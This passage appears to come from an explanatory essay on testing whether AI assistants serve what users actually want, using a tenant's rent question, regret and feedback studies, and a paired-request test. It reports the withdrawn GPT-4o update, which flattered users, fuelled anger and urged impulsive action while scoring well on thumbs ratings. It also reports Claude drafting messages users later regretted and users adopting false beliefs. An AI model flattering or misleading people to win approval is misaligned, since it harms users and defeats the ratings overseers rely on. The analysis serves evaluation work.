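Regret seems closer to what we want to know, because it concerns the decision itself, but it also depends on who gave the advice. In *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), people who relied on guidance while preparing and analysing data reported a median regret of 5.0 when it came from an AI and 2.0 when it came from an expert or a group of analysts. With no named source, the median was 3.5. Some of this difference may reflect their opinion of AI rather than the quality of the guidance. Regret also depends on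 luck. The tenant may regret moving to Riverside because her sister left in May, which no assistant could have predicted.

### Late facts and hidden choices

A tester doesn't have to wait a month to find out whether an answer left out something important. The tenant hears the answer and makes a provisional decision. The tester then shows her the commuting cost and the extra hour, and asks whether she would change her mind. Using the probabilities inferred from her question about rent, if 100 tenants heard only "It falls by 200", all of them would plan to move, and 72 would change their minds when they saw the fares.

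This tests the omission directly, but only for facts the tester thought of. If nobody mentions the noise from the railway, the test won't detect that the system left it out. Showing someone a fact after she has decided also suggests that it should matter. To measure this effect, the tester could show a second group something nearly irrelevant, such as the number on the electricity meter. If many of them also changed their minds, that suggestion would partly explain the first result.

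Another test is to hide some of a person's choices from the system and have it predict them. One study had GPT-4 question people about their preferences and tested its understanding this way, and the flight-booking study used unfamiliar flights for the same purpose. Good predictions suggest that the system has learned something that lasts beyond one request, but they can't separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

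Suppose the forgetful tenant next sees a flat with rent 150 lower than hers and fares 200 higher. A system that infers she cares only about rent correctly predicts that she will take it. Another system correctly infers that she cares about total cost but doesn't account for her forgetting fares, so it wrongly predicts that she will refuse. The test then favours the wrong reading. The tester can reduce this problem by listing all the costs beside each flat. The tenant then refuses the new flat, as the correct reading predicts. This still assumes that she reads the list and that people choose better when they know more.

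### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a well-documented case of a company trusting the wrong proxy for what people care about. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It would presumably have told a tenant who was excited about Riverside that Riverside was a wonderful idea.

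Among other changes, the update altered how the model used memory and newer data, and added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had good reason to think these ratings would be useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

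Before release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test results, and it released the update.

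The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests. If training on those ratings makes a model too agreeable, that model will tend to score well on a test that counts the same ratings. The expert testers' impressions were less precise, but they came from a different source, so they could differ from the ratings.

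The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let some users volunteer to try models early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with mistakes users eventually notice. OpenAI didn't say in either statement how much the thumbs ratings contributed,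 so the explanation rests on its own judgement.

### Corrections and regrets in real conversations

Logs of ordinary conversations avoid the problem of assigned aims, because users want something for themselves and sometimes correct the system or come back to complain. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled users' messages in 109 conversations by hand, looking for praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing out a mistake and correcting it, and asking for something the answer had left out.

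The conversations came from two public collections. In WildChat, where people mostly used chatbots for everyday tasks, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback. In LMSYS, where people were often comparing models, 43 of 74 did. Complaints were common later in conversations too, while praise was rare.

These figures don't mean that chatbots misread most requests. The sample is tiny, and the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study of feedback. People satisfied with the first answer may also leave without sending a second message. And someone who asks for labels on a chart may have wanted them all along or thought of them only after seeing the chart.

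Counting corrections automatically in a larger sample would be difficult. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models may do better. Praise was also hard to interpret, because some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request.

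The same researchers also tested automatic graders on requests that had led to complaints. They had a stronger model write two new answers to each request, one from the request alone and one with the help of the user's complaint. On the LMSYS requests, a grader given only the original request preferred the answer written with the complaint in 19 per cent of cases. When the grader was also given the complaint, this rose to 48 per cent. A grader given only the request may therefore mark down an answer for addressing what the user turned out to want.

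Regret is even harder to find in logs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, language models classified the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones. The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for cases where Claude had distorted people's beliefs or led them to act against their own values.

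Signs that this had affected someone's actions appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about one in 5,600. Typically, a user had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. Some wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition. Another 0.048 per cent, or about one in 2,100, showed signs that someone had adopted a false belief. Most of these people still held the belief and expressed no regret, so a search for regret alone would have missed them.

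Ratings had the same weakness. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, while those with signs that the user had acted and regretted it received a much lower share. Users seem to have marked Claude down when they noticed the harm and often approved when they didn't.

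Sharma and colleagues say their rates are probably lower bounds. They could examine only one conversation at a time, and a person who regrets a decision two weeks later may never tell the chatbot. The first stage of their screening also discarded about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe warning signs. The rates are shares of all conversations, about 40 per cent of which concerned software, so they are a poor measure of how often people regret following personal advice.

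Above all, a log doesn't contain the facts an answer left out. The forgetful tenant's log would contain only a question about rent, a correct figure and perhaps "thanks, that's great".

### A test with paired requests

A reader can test an assistant without waiting for anyone's regret by writing requests that have the same wording but come from people with different aims. The measure is how much worse off each person is after acting on the answer:

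Loss = value of her best decision − value of the decision she makes + cost of reading and of answering questions

The shop experiment used similar scoring, valuing the purchase instead of the conversation.

1. Write down the facts of the move, including the rent, the fares, the extra hour and a few dozen trivial effects.
2. Write one request and at least two aims that could plausibly lead someone to make it, where different aims call for different decisions.
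3. Fix in advance what each person believes before asking, such as that her journey to work won't change.
4. Give the request to the assistant several times, since its answers may vary, and work out what each person would do after each answer.
5. Calculate the losses and compare them with those from a literal answer and from an answer that lists every effect.

In the fourth step, each person's decision should follow a simple rule. She takes the best option for her aim, using only her starting beliefs and what the assistant has told her. If a language model played the tenant instead, it might bring up the fares unprompted, as the simulated customers did with their order numbers, and so hide the assistant's omission.

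Suppose, as before, that each extra fact costs her 1 a month in attention, and that there are 40 facts besides the rent. These are the monthly losses for the three aims:

| Answer to "What will moving to Riverside do to my rent?" | Rent alone | Total outgoings | Money and time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent only | 0 | 60 | 360 | 140 |
| Rent and commuting costs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every effect, and she reads them all | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
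| Every effect, but she stops after ten, before the commute | 10 | 70 | 370 | 150 |

The average gives each aim equal weight, so an assistant can't do well just by assuming the most common one. An assistant has added nothing useful if it does no better than the literal answer. If it does no better than the full list, it hasn't chosen well what to mention. The last row illustrates how a complete answer can be worse than a literal one if people stop reading.

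However, this request can't show whether the assistant worked out who was asking, because one short answer suits all three tenants. The test also needs requests where the right recommendation depends on who is asking. Suppose two tenants ask, "Should I take the Riverside flat?" Both know about the fares, and each has a sister in Riverside. On the earlier figures, the tenant who doesn't mind the extra hour would gain 140 a month by moving, while the tenant who minds it would lose 160.

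Without more information, the assistant can't recommend the right choice to both tenants. It can ask about the journey or explain what the decision depends on. In a second version, the tester adds a clue to each conversation. One tenant has mentioned that she enjoys reading on the bus, and the other that she hates getting home late. The assistant should now advise the first to move and the second to stay. If it tells both to stay, it is right about the second without having used either clue. The tester should therefore score each pair by the larger of its two losses, which is 140 here.

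The rule for making decisions is only a simplified stand-in for a person, so some of the pairs need human participants. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For Riverside, the tester could pay participants according to how well their decision serves the aim they have been given. Participants should learn about the fares only from the assistant, because if they learn about them any other way, they won't make the forgetful tenant's mistake.

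The tester still has to invent the aims, and will leave out whatever they tend to overlook. It would be better to find people who recently asked a question like this about a real move, ask them what they were trying to decide and what they later wished they had known, and write the pairs from their answers. Someone who moved to Riverside last year is more likely than the tester to know that the last bus leaves at nine.
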